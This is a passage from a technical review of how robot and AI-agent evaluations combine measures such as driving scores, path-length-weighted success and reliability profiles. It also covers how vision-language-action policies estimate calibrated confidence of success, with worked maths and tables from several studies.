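Huang and colleagues use such a product as a reference point. If a Mind2Act task needed one independent success of each kind, its success rate would be the Mind rate times the Act rate. GPT-6 Astra, which controls the arms through software tools, succeeded in 52.7% of Mind episodes and 39.0% of Act episodes. The product is about 20.5%, but Astra succeeded in only 12.0% of Mind2Act episodes. For π0.5, the Mind and Act rates were 3.5% and 12.0%, which gives a product of 0.4%, but its Mind2Act rate was 3.6%. Because the product is higher than Astra's actual rate but only about a ninth of π0.5's, no fixed correction works for both.

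The error also changes with difficulty.

| System and level | Mind | Act | Product | Mind2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, easy | 64.0% | 44.0% | 28.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hard | 44.0% | 34.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| π0.5, easy | 7.8% | 16.6% | 1.3% | 8.6% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the product is nearly right on easy tasks but five times too high on hard ones. Hard Mind2Act tasks chain many steps, each of which can fail, and the product allows for only one success of each kind. Many easy Mind2Act tasks involve a single order or item, so π0.5 can complete them with a practised movement and little memory. The three groups also contain different tasks, so a gap between the product and the actual rate doesn't show that a system is bad at combining memory and movement. Huang and colleagues similarly caution that low Mind2Act results could come from the longer tasks or from an early slip.

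Robot navigation has a widely used product of a different kind, success weighted by path length (SPL), which Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)} .$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if the robot reaches the goal in episode $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that always arrives but travels twice the shortest distance has an SPL of 0.5, and so does a robot that takes the shortest path half the time and gets lost the other half, even though their success rates are 1 and 0.5. SPL gives only a lower limit on the success rate, because the path ratio is never greater than 1. It also penalizes a sensible detour around a wet floor as much as aimless wandering of the same length.

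### A driving score that rose when the car stopped

CARLA is an open simulator for self-driving cars with a public leaderboard. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes by a penalty for infractions. In the first version, the penalty starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor below 1 for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* gives factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

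A car that drives half the route without an infraction and then stops scores 50. If it instead finishes the route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light in the second half, it scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

Stopping pays even more on long routes. If a car would commit $k$ infractions at an even rate over the full route, each with factor $p$, its score after a fraction $x$ of the route is roughly

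$$D(x) = 100\,x\,p^{kx},$$

which peaks at $x = 1/(k \ln(1/p))$. A car that would run ten red lights does best to stop after 28% of the route. It then scores 10.3, compared with 2.8 for finishing.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) identified this flaw and proposed a change to the metric. The leaderboard's second version had the same kind of penalty, and its public validation routes averaged 12.4 km with about 100 traffic scenarios each. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) therefore uses a normalized driving score on those routes.

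Entrants did exploit the flaw. CARLA reports that they learned to end the simulation after a certain share of the route instead of trying to finish it, and so worked on finding the best moment to stop instead of on better driving. In March 2025 it replaced the penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new one as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is a coefficient for their severity. With an even rate of infractions, the score now always rises as the car drives on. The change doesn't remove every reason to stop, though. A car that has driven 90% of the route cleanly scores 90 if it stops. If the last stretch is certain to bring an infraction with a coefficient of 0.5, finishing scores only 100 / 1.5 = 67.

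A driving score of 84 doesn't mean an 84% chance of a successful drive. Zimmerlin and colleagues report results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes where a drive counts as a success only if its driving score is 100. Their system, TransFuser++, had an average driving score of 84.2 and a success rate of 67.3%. Two older systems, TCP and VAD, had different driving scores (40.7 and 42.4) but the same success rate of 15.0%. A third, AD-MLP, had a driving score of 18.1 and no successes.

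### Minimum thresholds and separate profiles

A third way to combine measures is a pass/fail gate, which accepts a robot only if every measure reaches a minimum. In an invented example, robot A completes 98% of its tasks and breaks nothing in 68% of episodes. Robot B completes 80% of its tasks and breaks nothing in 85% of episodes.

| Rule | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 83.0% | 82.5% |
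| Product | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| At least 75% on both | fails | passes |
| At least 90% success and 65% without breakage | passes | fails |

Robot A scores higher on the average and robot B on the product, while the gate's result depends on the thresholds. A gate stops a robot from making up for frequent breakage with a high success rate, but it ignores differences above the threshold, so a robot that just passes is rated the same as one that never fails. A robot whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold also passes or fails by chance, passing about half the time however many trials the tester runs.

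The alternative is to report the measures separately, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does for language-model agents that browse the web or handle customer requests. It reports 12 measures in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out alike, and robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail or instructions are reworded. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

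These measures are designed to leave out how often the agent succeeds, so an agent can score as reliable even if it is usually wrong. If $\hat p$ is the success rate on one task over repeated runs, the consistency of its outcomes is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect 1, like one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, so an agent that always fails and always states zero confidence also gets a perfect score on that measure.

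Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score, but they leave safety out because an average hides rare disasters, such as an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their separate safety score would hardly reveal the problem either. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, which gives this agent 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. They suggest that organizations use minimum levels of consistency and safety as a gate before an agent moves from a trial to real use.

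The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. On GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, discrimination didn't improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. A single predictability score could have risen while the agents became no better at recognizing which of their answers were wrong. A robot needs that ability most when it has to decide whether to stop.

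### Choosing measures by their correlation with success

A benchmark can select measures that correlate with success instead of setting weights by judgement. Wang and colleagues do this for RoboPhyscore, the second composite in *RoboPhys-3D*. They use three measures of success: how often a simulated robot completes the task when it carries out the movements in a predicted video, how well π0.5 performs after training on such videos, and whether a vision-language model judges that the video shows a completed task. Of the other 47 measures, they keep the eight whose correlation with all three is above 0.70, and RoboPhyscore is the average of those eight.

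The study covers only four world models. If the data are normally distributed, an unrelated measure's correlation across four independent data points is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so it would exceed 0.70 about 15% of the time. Among 47 unrelated measures, about seven would pass any given test of the three by chance.

The correlations use more data points than that. Wang and colleagues also process each model's videos with four methods of 3D reconstruction and include true recordings, which gives 25 combinations. If these were independent, an unrelated measure would pass a test less than once in 10,000 tries, but five versions of the same model's videos share most of that model's strengths and faults. The real chance of a lucky pass must therefore lie between the two figures, and only tests on more world models could narrow it down.

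Requiring three correlations instead of one adds less protection than it seems to, because the first two success measures have a correlation of 0.999 with each other. A measure that passes the test against one will almost always pass the test against the other.

It isn't clear that the average of eight measures is better than the best single one. RoboPhyscore, which is that average, correlates at 0.955 with success at carrying out the movements and at 0.946 with success after training. One of its eight measures, which compares the features of predicted and real videos, reaches 0.967 and 0.962 by itself. RoboPhyscore does better only on the vision-language model's verdicts, at 0.870 against 0.829. Wang and colleagues prefer eight measures because they cover more aspects of a video and agree better with human ratings. All these correlations come from the same combinations that were used to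 select the measures, so they are probably higher than they would be for new world models.

The paper's two composite scores also rank two world models differently. The score that uses all 50 measures puts CogVideoX above RoboDreamer (2.25 against 2.12 out of 4), while RoboPhyscore puts RoboDreamer slightly higher (0.349 against 0.336). Neither score is a probability of success. Even true recordings, without any reconstruction, get a RoboPhyscore of only 0.84.

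### What composites are good for

Composite scores can still be useful. A buyer choosing one robot for a job and a developer choosing which version to release must both weigh speed against success, and a published formula at least makes that trade-off visible. A composite can also track progress if its formula stays the same, which is why CARLA advises against comparing scores from before and after it changed its penalty.

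The most useful combined scores have a unit that means something to the buyer, such as dollars per success. Huang and colleagues report the cost of using each language model in Mind2Act World. GPT-6 Astra costs $25.13 per episode and succeeds in 34.6% of episodes, which comes to $72.70 per success. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs $1.24 per episode and succeeds in 6.6%, or $18.90 per success. However, DeepSeek fails about 14 times for each success, while GPT-6 Astra fails about twice. If each failure costs the owner more than about $4.35 to clean up, GPT-6 Astra is cheaper per success with cleanup included.

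Here the weight is the cost of a failure, which the owner can estimate rather than choose by preference, so the result is a sensible basis for a purchase.

### Fit the measures to outcomes

To turn measures into a probability, a developer has to record them for many attempts, along with whether each attempt succeeded. A standard method is logistic regression, which estimates the probability as

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}} .$$

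The inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ describe the current attempt, such as whether the plan names an absent object, how long the robot took to respond and whether something hides the bowl. Fitting sets the coefficients $b_0,\dots,b_k$ to the values that give the lowest negative log-likelihood on the recorded attempts. The score is still a weighted sum passed through a curve, but the weights now depend on recorded outcomes.

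The robot's overall success rate and number of demonstrations are the same in every attempt, so for one robot they can only affect the baseline $b_0$. Some measures matter only in combination. For example, latency matters most when the bowl moves, so the developer should add latency times the bowl's speed as an input, much as the fitted latency model combines delay with target speed.

The two robots described at the start of the section can also be told apart by their outcomes. Suppose that, for each robot, a program predicts the success rate observed with a hallucination when there is one, and the rate observed without a hallucination when there isn't.

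| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the constant forecaster | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Brier score using hallucinations | 0.047 | 0.089 |
| AUROC using hallucinations | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Checking for hallucinations nearly halves the first robot's Brier score but barely lowers the second's, although both robots hallucinate equally often.

A model fitted to few cases can be overconfident. The first robot failed in all 50 attempts with a hallucination, so an unrestricted fit would put the chance of success after a hallucination at essentially zero. But by the rule of three, 50 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that keeps the coefficients from growing too large.

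The developer then has to test the probabilities on attempts left out of the fit. Actions from the same episode share an outcome, so they must go all into the fit or all into the test. If the robot will work in new kitchens, the test should use kitchens that were not in the fit. Retraining the policy or moving it to a slower computer requires a new test and often a new fit.

An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time, a developer fitting five coefficients would need about 50 failures, which would take about 500 recorded attempts, plus more attempts for the test.

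## Can a robot's own action probabilities give a calibrated confidence?

A robot's own action probabilities can give a useful confidence, but usually only after someone has fitted them to a record of which episodes succeeded. Token-based VLA models already compute these probabilities at every step, so they require no extra computation and depend on the current camera image. However, they measure how strongly the policy favors its next movement, and a policy can assign high probability to a movement that won't help.

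### From seven probabilities to one number

OpenVLA divides the range of each of its seven movement dimensions into 256 values and computes a probability for every value. Zollo and Zemel take the probability of the chosen value in each dimension and average them:

$$c_t = \frac{m_{t,1}+m_{t,2}+\dots+m_{t,D}}{D} .$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions and $m_{t,d}$ is the probability of the chosen value in dimension $d$ at time $t$. Suppose the chosen values have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 for shifting the hand, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 for turning it, and 0.95 for the gripper. The confidence is the average of these seven numbers, 0.85, while the probability of the whole action is their product, 0.30. Zollo and Zemel use the average so that a robot with more dimensions doesn't automatically get a lower confidence. That is sensible, but the average isn't the probability of any event.

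The individual probabilities can also be misleading. If the policy splits its probability evenly between two neighbouring values out of 256, that dimension contributes only 0.5, although both values produce almost the same movement.

Zollo and Zemel also tried other ways of combining the probabilities. Averaging gave the lowest ECE overall, 0.137 across four models. But for UniVLA, which succeeds in about 96% of episodes, taking the highest probability gave an ECE of 0.049, compared with 0.123 for averaging. The highest probability is nearly always close to 1, so this rule predicts near-certain success almost every time, and it is well calibrated for UniVLA only because UniVLA rarely fails.

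### 22 tests before the first movement

The main experiment covers OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA on the four LIBERO suites, plus two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three suites. Each of the 22 combinations of model and suite has 500 episodes. Zollo and Zemel recorded the confidence before the robot moved, when a warning would be most useful, and sorted the episodes into 12 equal bins.

The first version of their study concluded that policies that succeed more often are also better calibrated. The latest version instead treats the link between action probabilities and success as something to test, because these probabilities were not trained on episode outcomes. The table shows two of the models, and its last column gives the Brier score of the constant forecaster, calculated from the success rate.

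| Policy and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, objects | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, positions | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, goals | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| NORA, objects | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| NORA, positions | 89.4% | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
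| NORA, goals | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| NORA, long tasks | 67.4% | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.220 |

OpenVLA's calibration error rises steadily as its success rate falls, and MolmoAct's tends to do the same. NORA and UniVLA show no clear trend. NORA's largest error, 0.210, is on the suite where it succeeds most. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of that error because confidence can't exceed 1, so NORA is mostly underconfident there. Zollo and Zemel suggest that training acts more directly on the movement values in OpenVLA and MolmoAct, whereas UniVLA and NORA generate compressed codes that other software turns into movements.

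Brier scores improve with the success rate for all four models, but this is weak evidence of skill. The uncertainty term of the Brier score shrinks as the success rate rises above 50%, so even the constant forecaster's score improves.

In all 22 combinations, the raw confidence has a worse Brier score than the constant forecaster. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecaster because it needs a record of outcomes to know the average success rate. Still, anyone with that record would do better to state the average than to use the raw confidence. Zollo and Zemel also replaced each episode's confidence with the average confidence for that model and suite. The Brier scores generally changed little, so before the first movement, the differences in confidence between episodes carried little usable information.

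### How much of a calibration error is noise?

Each bin holds about 42 episodes. If the true success rate in a bin is 80%, the standard error of the observed rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{42}} \approx 0.062 .$$

Chance deviations of this size don't cancel out in the ECE, because it adds up the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard error, so a perfectly calibrated robot would have a measured ECE of about 0.05. In repeated tests, its ECE would usually fall between 0.03 and 0.07.

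This noise depends on the success rate, adding about 0.04 to the ECE at 88% success and 0.06 at 53%. OpenVLA's ECE of 0.060 on the object suite is therefore only slightly above what chance alone would produce, while its 0.381 on long tasks clearly reflects real miscalibration. Running four times as many episodes would halve the noise, while using 50 bins of ten episodes would raise it to about 0.10. Zollo and Zemel report 95% intervals from resampling the episodes, which show how much the ECE could vary but don't remove its upward bias.

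### Confidence during an episode

Zollo and Zemel next tracked confidence through whole episodes, using OpenVLA and one compressed version of it on three suites. In all six model-suite combinations, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the episode, then levelled off or got worse. UniVLA showed a similar pattern. By the middle of an episode, the camera has shown how the approach to the object is going, and the gap in average confidence between successful and failed episodes is largest.

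The gap closes again near the end because action probabilities can stay high after an irreversible failure, for instance while the robot moves its empty gripper to the drawer. The formula for $c_t$ does not depend on whether the task can still succeed.

A robot can't use "halfway" directly because it doesn't know in advance how long the episode will last. The measure also compares episodes at different time steps. If successes take 100 steps and failures run until a limit of 200, halfway is step 50 for successes and step 100 for failures. Zollo and Zemel therefore present the pattern as a diagnosis and suggest that a working monitor could estimate progress from elapsed time or from the images.

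Averaging the confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the episode but generally made the ECE worse. Failed episodes got lower confidence than successful ones, but it was still much too high. At the end of the episode, almost none of the cases in the lowest-confidence bin succeeded, although their confidence was still high. A fitted curve can correct this because cases with higher confidence already tend to succeed more often.

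### Averaging over 20 rewordings

A policy's confidence can change when someone rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. Zollo and Zemel's first remedy, a prompt ensemble, averages out this variation. A language model writes 20 rewordings of the instruction, such as "lift" for "pick up". The policy processes the same camera image with each rewording, and the average of its 20 confidences becomes the new confidence. The robot still follows the original instruction.

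| Policy and suite | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, objects | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| OpenVLA, positions | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| OpenVLA, goals | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| NORA, positions | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| UniVLA, positions | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| MolmoAct, positions | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

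The method clearly helps OpenVLA and does little for the other models. On the object suite, OpenVLA's new ECE is no higher than expected for a perfectly calibrated robot. But its Brier score there is only slightly better than the constant forecaster's 0.106, and it is still worse than the constant forecaster on the other two suites. Rewording therefore brings the confidence closer to the success rate but adds little information about which episodes will fail.

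Rewording the instruction also changes the proposed action. All six motion values matched the originals in only 13% of cases on the position suite, 43% on the object suite and 10% on the goal suite. The differences were mostly small, but the average still includes confidence in movements the robot won't make.

### A separate curve for each dimension

Platt scaling corrects a confidence by passing it through an S-shaped curve, which is a logistic regression with the confidence as its only input:

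$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)}} .$$

A developer fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to episodes with known outcomes. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=-3$, for example, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and 0.7 becomes 0.62, while the robot's actions stay the same.

Zollo and Zemel found that the ECE varied by up to a factor of two between movement dimensions, and no dimension was consistently best or worst. They therefore fit a separate curve for each dimension and average the results:

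$$\tilde c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_d\, m_{t,d}+\beta_d)}} ,$$

where $m_{t,d}$ is the chosen value's probability, as before. They tested this on MolmoAct and three versions of OpenVLA with two suites. Each time, they fitted the curves to a random 100 of the 500 episodes and measured the ECE on the other 400, and they repeated this 1,000 times. Separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases.

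The 1,000 repetitions all use the same 500 episodes, so they show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, but not how well it would hold in new episodes. The fits also use few failures, about 17 in 100 episodes for OpenVLA on the position suite.

Averaging can give the wrong probability even if every curve is perfect. Suppose half of all episodes succeed, and two dimensions each give a calibrated estimate of 0.8. If the estimates are independent within successes and within failures, the probability of success is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94, but the average is 0.8.

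A curve fitted to a whole suite can also be wrong for a single task. In a separate test of OpenVLA on the goal suite, *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 48% for the drawer task to 92% for turning on the stove. A confidence of 76% would match the suite's average but be 28 points too high for the drawer task.

### Short periods of doubt

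Tang and colleagues argue that averaging uncertainty over time discards the most useful part of the signal. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one value has all the probability and highest when all values are equally likely. In many failed episodes, entropy is low most of the time and rises only briefly around the mistake, so averaging over the whole episode hides the rise.

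They therefore compute the average entropy over every stretch of, say, 70 steps and keep the highest average. Another version gives more weight to moments when the arm reverses direction and learns a weight for each dimension from half of the episodes. The table gives the AUROC for OpenVLA on the other half.

| Score | Positions | Objects | Goals | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the episode | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
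| Highest 70-step average | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| With fitted weights | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

The fitted weights were usually highest for the gripper and often high for vertical movement, which is consistent with many failures happening during grasping or lifting. Weights fitted on the position suite alone gave an AUROC of 0.715 on the long tasks, so some of the pattern carries over.

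Some of the improvement may come from episode length. Because LIBERO stops an episode when it succeeds, failed episodes tend to be longer. They contain more 70-step stretches, so their highest average tends to be higher even if entropy is unrelated to failure. The score also covers the whole episode, so these figures don't show how early it would give a warning.

### Learning from the next estimate

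A confidence that a robot updates as it works needs a scoring rule for every moment of the episode. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, use a sequential Brier score:

$$\text{BS}_{\text{seq}}(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h_t)-Y)^2\big] .$$

Here $f(h_t)$ is the probability stated after the history $h_t$, and $Y$ is the eventual outcome. Suppose the true probability of success given this history is $v$. The expected penalty for stating $f$ is then

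$$v(1-f)^2+(1-v)f^2 = (f-v)^2 + v(1-v) .$$

The last term doesn't depend on $f$, so the penalty is lowest when $f=v$, the policy's value function. Estimating value functions is a standard problem in reinforcement learning, so methods for doing so can be used for calibration.

The obvious training method uses the final outcome as the target at every step. *Temporal-difference* learning instead uses the next estimate as the target, and the outcome only at the last step. For an episode with $T$ steps and outcome $y$, the loss is

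$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f^-(h_{t+1})\big)^2+\big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2 ,$$

where $f^-$ is an older copy of the predictor, which the training program replaces from time to time so that the targets don't shift with every update.

In an invented example, a three-step attempt at the drawer task fails. The current estimates are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, so the loss is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.66. Each update moves every estimate halfway to its target.

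| | Reaching | Holding | Above the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Target | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| After one update | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| After two updates | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| After three updates | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The failure first lowers the estimate for the last step, then the estimate for each earlier step in turn. If this were the only episode, all three estimates would eventually reach zero, as they would if the target were the final outcome.

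The two methods differ when episodes pass through the same stage. Suppose 100 training episodes reach a firm hold and 80 of them succeed. Only one of the 100 began with the bowl half hidden, and it failed. Training on final outcomes would give a half-hidden bowl a success probability of 0, based on that one attempt. Temporal-difference learning would give 0.8, because the attempt reached a firm hold and 80% of episodes that did so succeeded. This is the better estimate if a firm hold is equally good however the robot got there. If a half-hidden bowl leads to a worse grip that the predictor can't detect, 0.8 is too high.

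### Results in simulation and on physical arms

For OpenVLA, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues feed the ten highest probabilities in each action dimension into a small network with a memory of earlier steps. They also apply their loss to the policy's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an action. The failure detector in *SAFE* (2025) also takes these features as input, but it is trained on final outcomes.

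The tests use LIBERO's long tasks and recordings from two physical arms, a WidowX (532 episodes) and a Franka (780 episodes). The predictors were trained on some tasks and tested on others, across 21 random splits. The table gives Brier scores on the new tasks. The constant forecaster's score again comes from each policy's overall success rate. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates tokens.

| Policy and test | Constant forecaster | Probabilities, final outcome | Probabilities, temporal difference | Features, temporal difference |
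|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.250 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.218 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.085 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.163 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.248 | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.153 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.215 |

Temporal-difference training on action probabilities beat training on final outcomes in every row, by a wide margin on the WidowX but by only 0.009 for OpenVLA in simulation. It also beat the constant forecaster except with UniVLA, which succeeds in 90.6% of episodes. One possible reason is that the training gave the rarer outcome extra weight, which pushes the estimates for a very successful policy down toward 50%.

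A lower Brier score didn't always come with better discrimination. For OpenVLA in simulation, switching the feature-based network from final outcomes to temporal differences improved its Brier score from 0.255 to 0.218 but lowered its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.65.

The predictors need training data from the robot they will be used on. One trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO had an AUROC of 0.54 on the WidowX, close to chance, and a Brier score of 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. The training data also needs to include enough failures. In one simulated test with internal features, discarding 90% of the failed training episodes cut the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.59.

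Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used their predictor to choose actions. At each step, OpenVLA proposed ten actions, a simulator computed the result of each, and the robot took the one with the highest predicted success. On three new tasks, the success rate rose by 13 points to 55%, compared with 50% when a predictor trained on final outcomes chose the actions. A physical robot would need an accurate world model in place of the simulator.

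### Do action probabilities carry enough information?

*SAFE* reports that token probabilities detect failures poorly. On new long tasks from LIBERO, four formulas based on OpenVLA's probabilities or entropies had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54, while SAFE's own detectors, trained on internal features, reached 0.72 and 0.73. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, however, conclude that action probabilities are competitive.

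The measurements hardly conflict. *SAFE* compares fixed formulas applied to probabilities with networks trained on features, so the two methods differ in both input and training. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also found fixed formulas close to chance, but then trained a network on the probabilities. The table gives their AUROCs on new tasks. The comparison slightly favors features because the last column shows the best of five feature-based networks.

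| Policy and test | Average probability, no training | Probabilities, temporal difference | Best with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

In simulation, the probabilities are about as informative as the features once a network is trained to use them. On both physical arms, the features score about ten points higher, and on the Franka the probabilities are only slightly better than chance. A developer with access to the features should probably use them on a real robot. The probabilities are still useful when a company offers a policy as an online service and shows customers only the policy's outputs.

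How poorly fixed formulas perform also depends on the choice of tasks. Tang and colleagues found that average entropy had an AUROC of 0.468 on LIBERO's long tasks, which both studies used, but 0.845 on the position suite.

### Training the policy to be less sure when it fails

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changes the probabilities themselves. The method retrains a small set of added weights in OpenVLA so that its average action probability is higher in successful episodes than in failed ones. Each training example pairs a moment from a success with a moment from a failure at the same task, at nearly the same fraction of the episode. If $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the two confidences, the loss is

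$$\big[\max(0,\; 0.2 - c^+ + c^-)\big]^2 .$$

If the successful episode has a confidence of 0.85 and the failed one 0.80, the loss is (0.2 − 0.05)² = 0.0225. The loss is zero when the successful episode's confidence is higher by at least 0.2.

Godwin trained on 11,378 such pairs from LIBERO's long tasks and tested on 100 other starting positions. A score based on the least certain dimension had an AUROC of 0.45 before training and 0.73 afterwards, averaged over readings at steps 130 and 260. A simple linear predictor on the unchanged policy's features reached 0.64. The best CalVLA score reached 0.74, but the 95% interval for this 0.10 difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so the linear predictor may be just as good.

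The linear predictor also does not change the robot's behaviour, whereas CalVLA training can change which action is most probable. After this training, the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%, with 58, 54 and 53 successes in three training runs, though a drop this small could be chance. The training also labels whole episodes, so it may lower the policy's confidence in good movements that came before an unrelated mistake.

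Godwin claims to improve discrimination but not calibration, which the study didn't test. The loss depends only on the difference between two confidences, so adding 0.1 to both doesn't change it. A policy that gave every success a confidence of 0.95 and every failure 0.75 would have zero loss and an AUROC of 1, even though every episode given 0.75 would fail. Platt scaling could correct this, but the developer would have to fit the curve to new episodes from the retrained policy.

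## How is uncertainty estimated when a policy gives no action probabilities?

Researchers estimate uncertainty for these policies by checking whether the current situation resembles the training demonstrations, or whether slightly different versions of the policy choose the same action. Most of the resulting scores only rank situations by uncertainty. Turning a score into a probability of success requires a record of successful and failed episodes, as it does for action probabilities.

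### From random numbers to an action chunk

π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA generate actions by flow matching. The policy starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form an action chunk. A learned velocity field gives the direction and size of each step, based on the current numbers, the camera images and the instruction. SmolVLA turns 350 random numbers into 50 actions of seven numbers each, in ten steps.

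Suppose a chunk contained a single number, the distance to lower the gripper, and every demonstrator lowered it by 2 cm. A policy that starts from a random value of 0.4 would reach 2.0 in two equal steps of 0.8. Starting from −1, it would reach 2.0 in two steps of 1.5. If half the demonstrators had lowered the gripper by 5 cm instead, some random starting values would end near 2 and others near 5.

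Diffusion policies also start from random noise. Their network predicts the noise in the action chunk, and the policy removes it over a fixed number of steps (*VLS*, 2026).

Neither process computes the probability of the action it produces. On a continuous scale, any exact value has a probability of zero, so an action can only have a probability density, which depends on the units. If a distance is equally likely to lie anywhere in a 10 cm range, its density is 0.1 per centimetre, or 10 per metre.

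A developer could calculate the probability density of a finished action chunk by tracking how the velocity field expands or contracts the space around it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) says this requires too much computation to be practical for outputs with many dimensions. According to *π_RL* (2025), the calculation is also inaccurate when the policy generates the chunk in few steps.

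Even an exact density, like a token probability, measures how well an action matches the demonstrator's, not whether the action will succeed. This is true of the policy in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026), which makes the density easy to compute by predicting an action and the likely size of its error.

A simpler measure is the spread of several action chunks generated from different random numbers for the same image. If demonstrators took the bowl by either side of the rim, the chunks will differ even though both grasps work. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not reduce. The spread can also be small when the policy fails, such as when it generates 20 nearly identical chunks that all miss the bowl.

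*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) describes an uncertainty measure for a single chunk, based on how strongly the velocity field draws nearby points together. Strong contraction means low uncertainty about that chunk, even if another random start would lead to the other rim.

### Counting demonstrations with coin flips

In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate how many successful demonstrations resemble the current situation. They assign every moment in the demonstrations a random list of 64 values, each +1 or −1. A small network then learns to predict these lists from the policy's internal features, the robot's physical state and the step number. Because the values are random, the network's best prediction for several identical moments is the average of their lists.

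If a moment occurs only once ($n=1$), the network can memorize its list of coin flips. Each output is then +1 or −1, so its square is 1. If four identical moments have different lists ($n=4$), each output is the average of four coin flips, which have 16 equally likely outcomes.

| Average of four flips | Ways | Square |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 2 | 1 |
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

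The expected square is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.25) / 16 = 0.25, or 1/4. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} c_r\right)^{2}\right]=\frac{1}{n},$$

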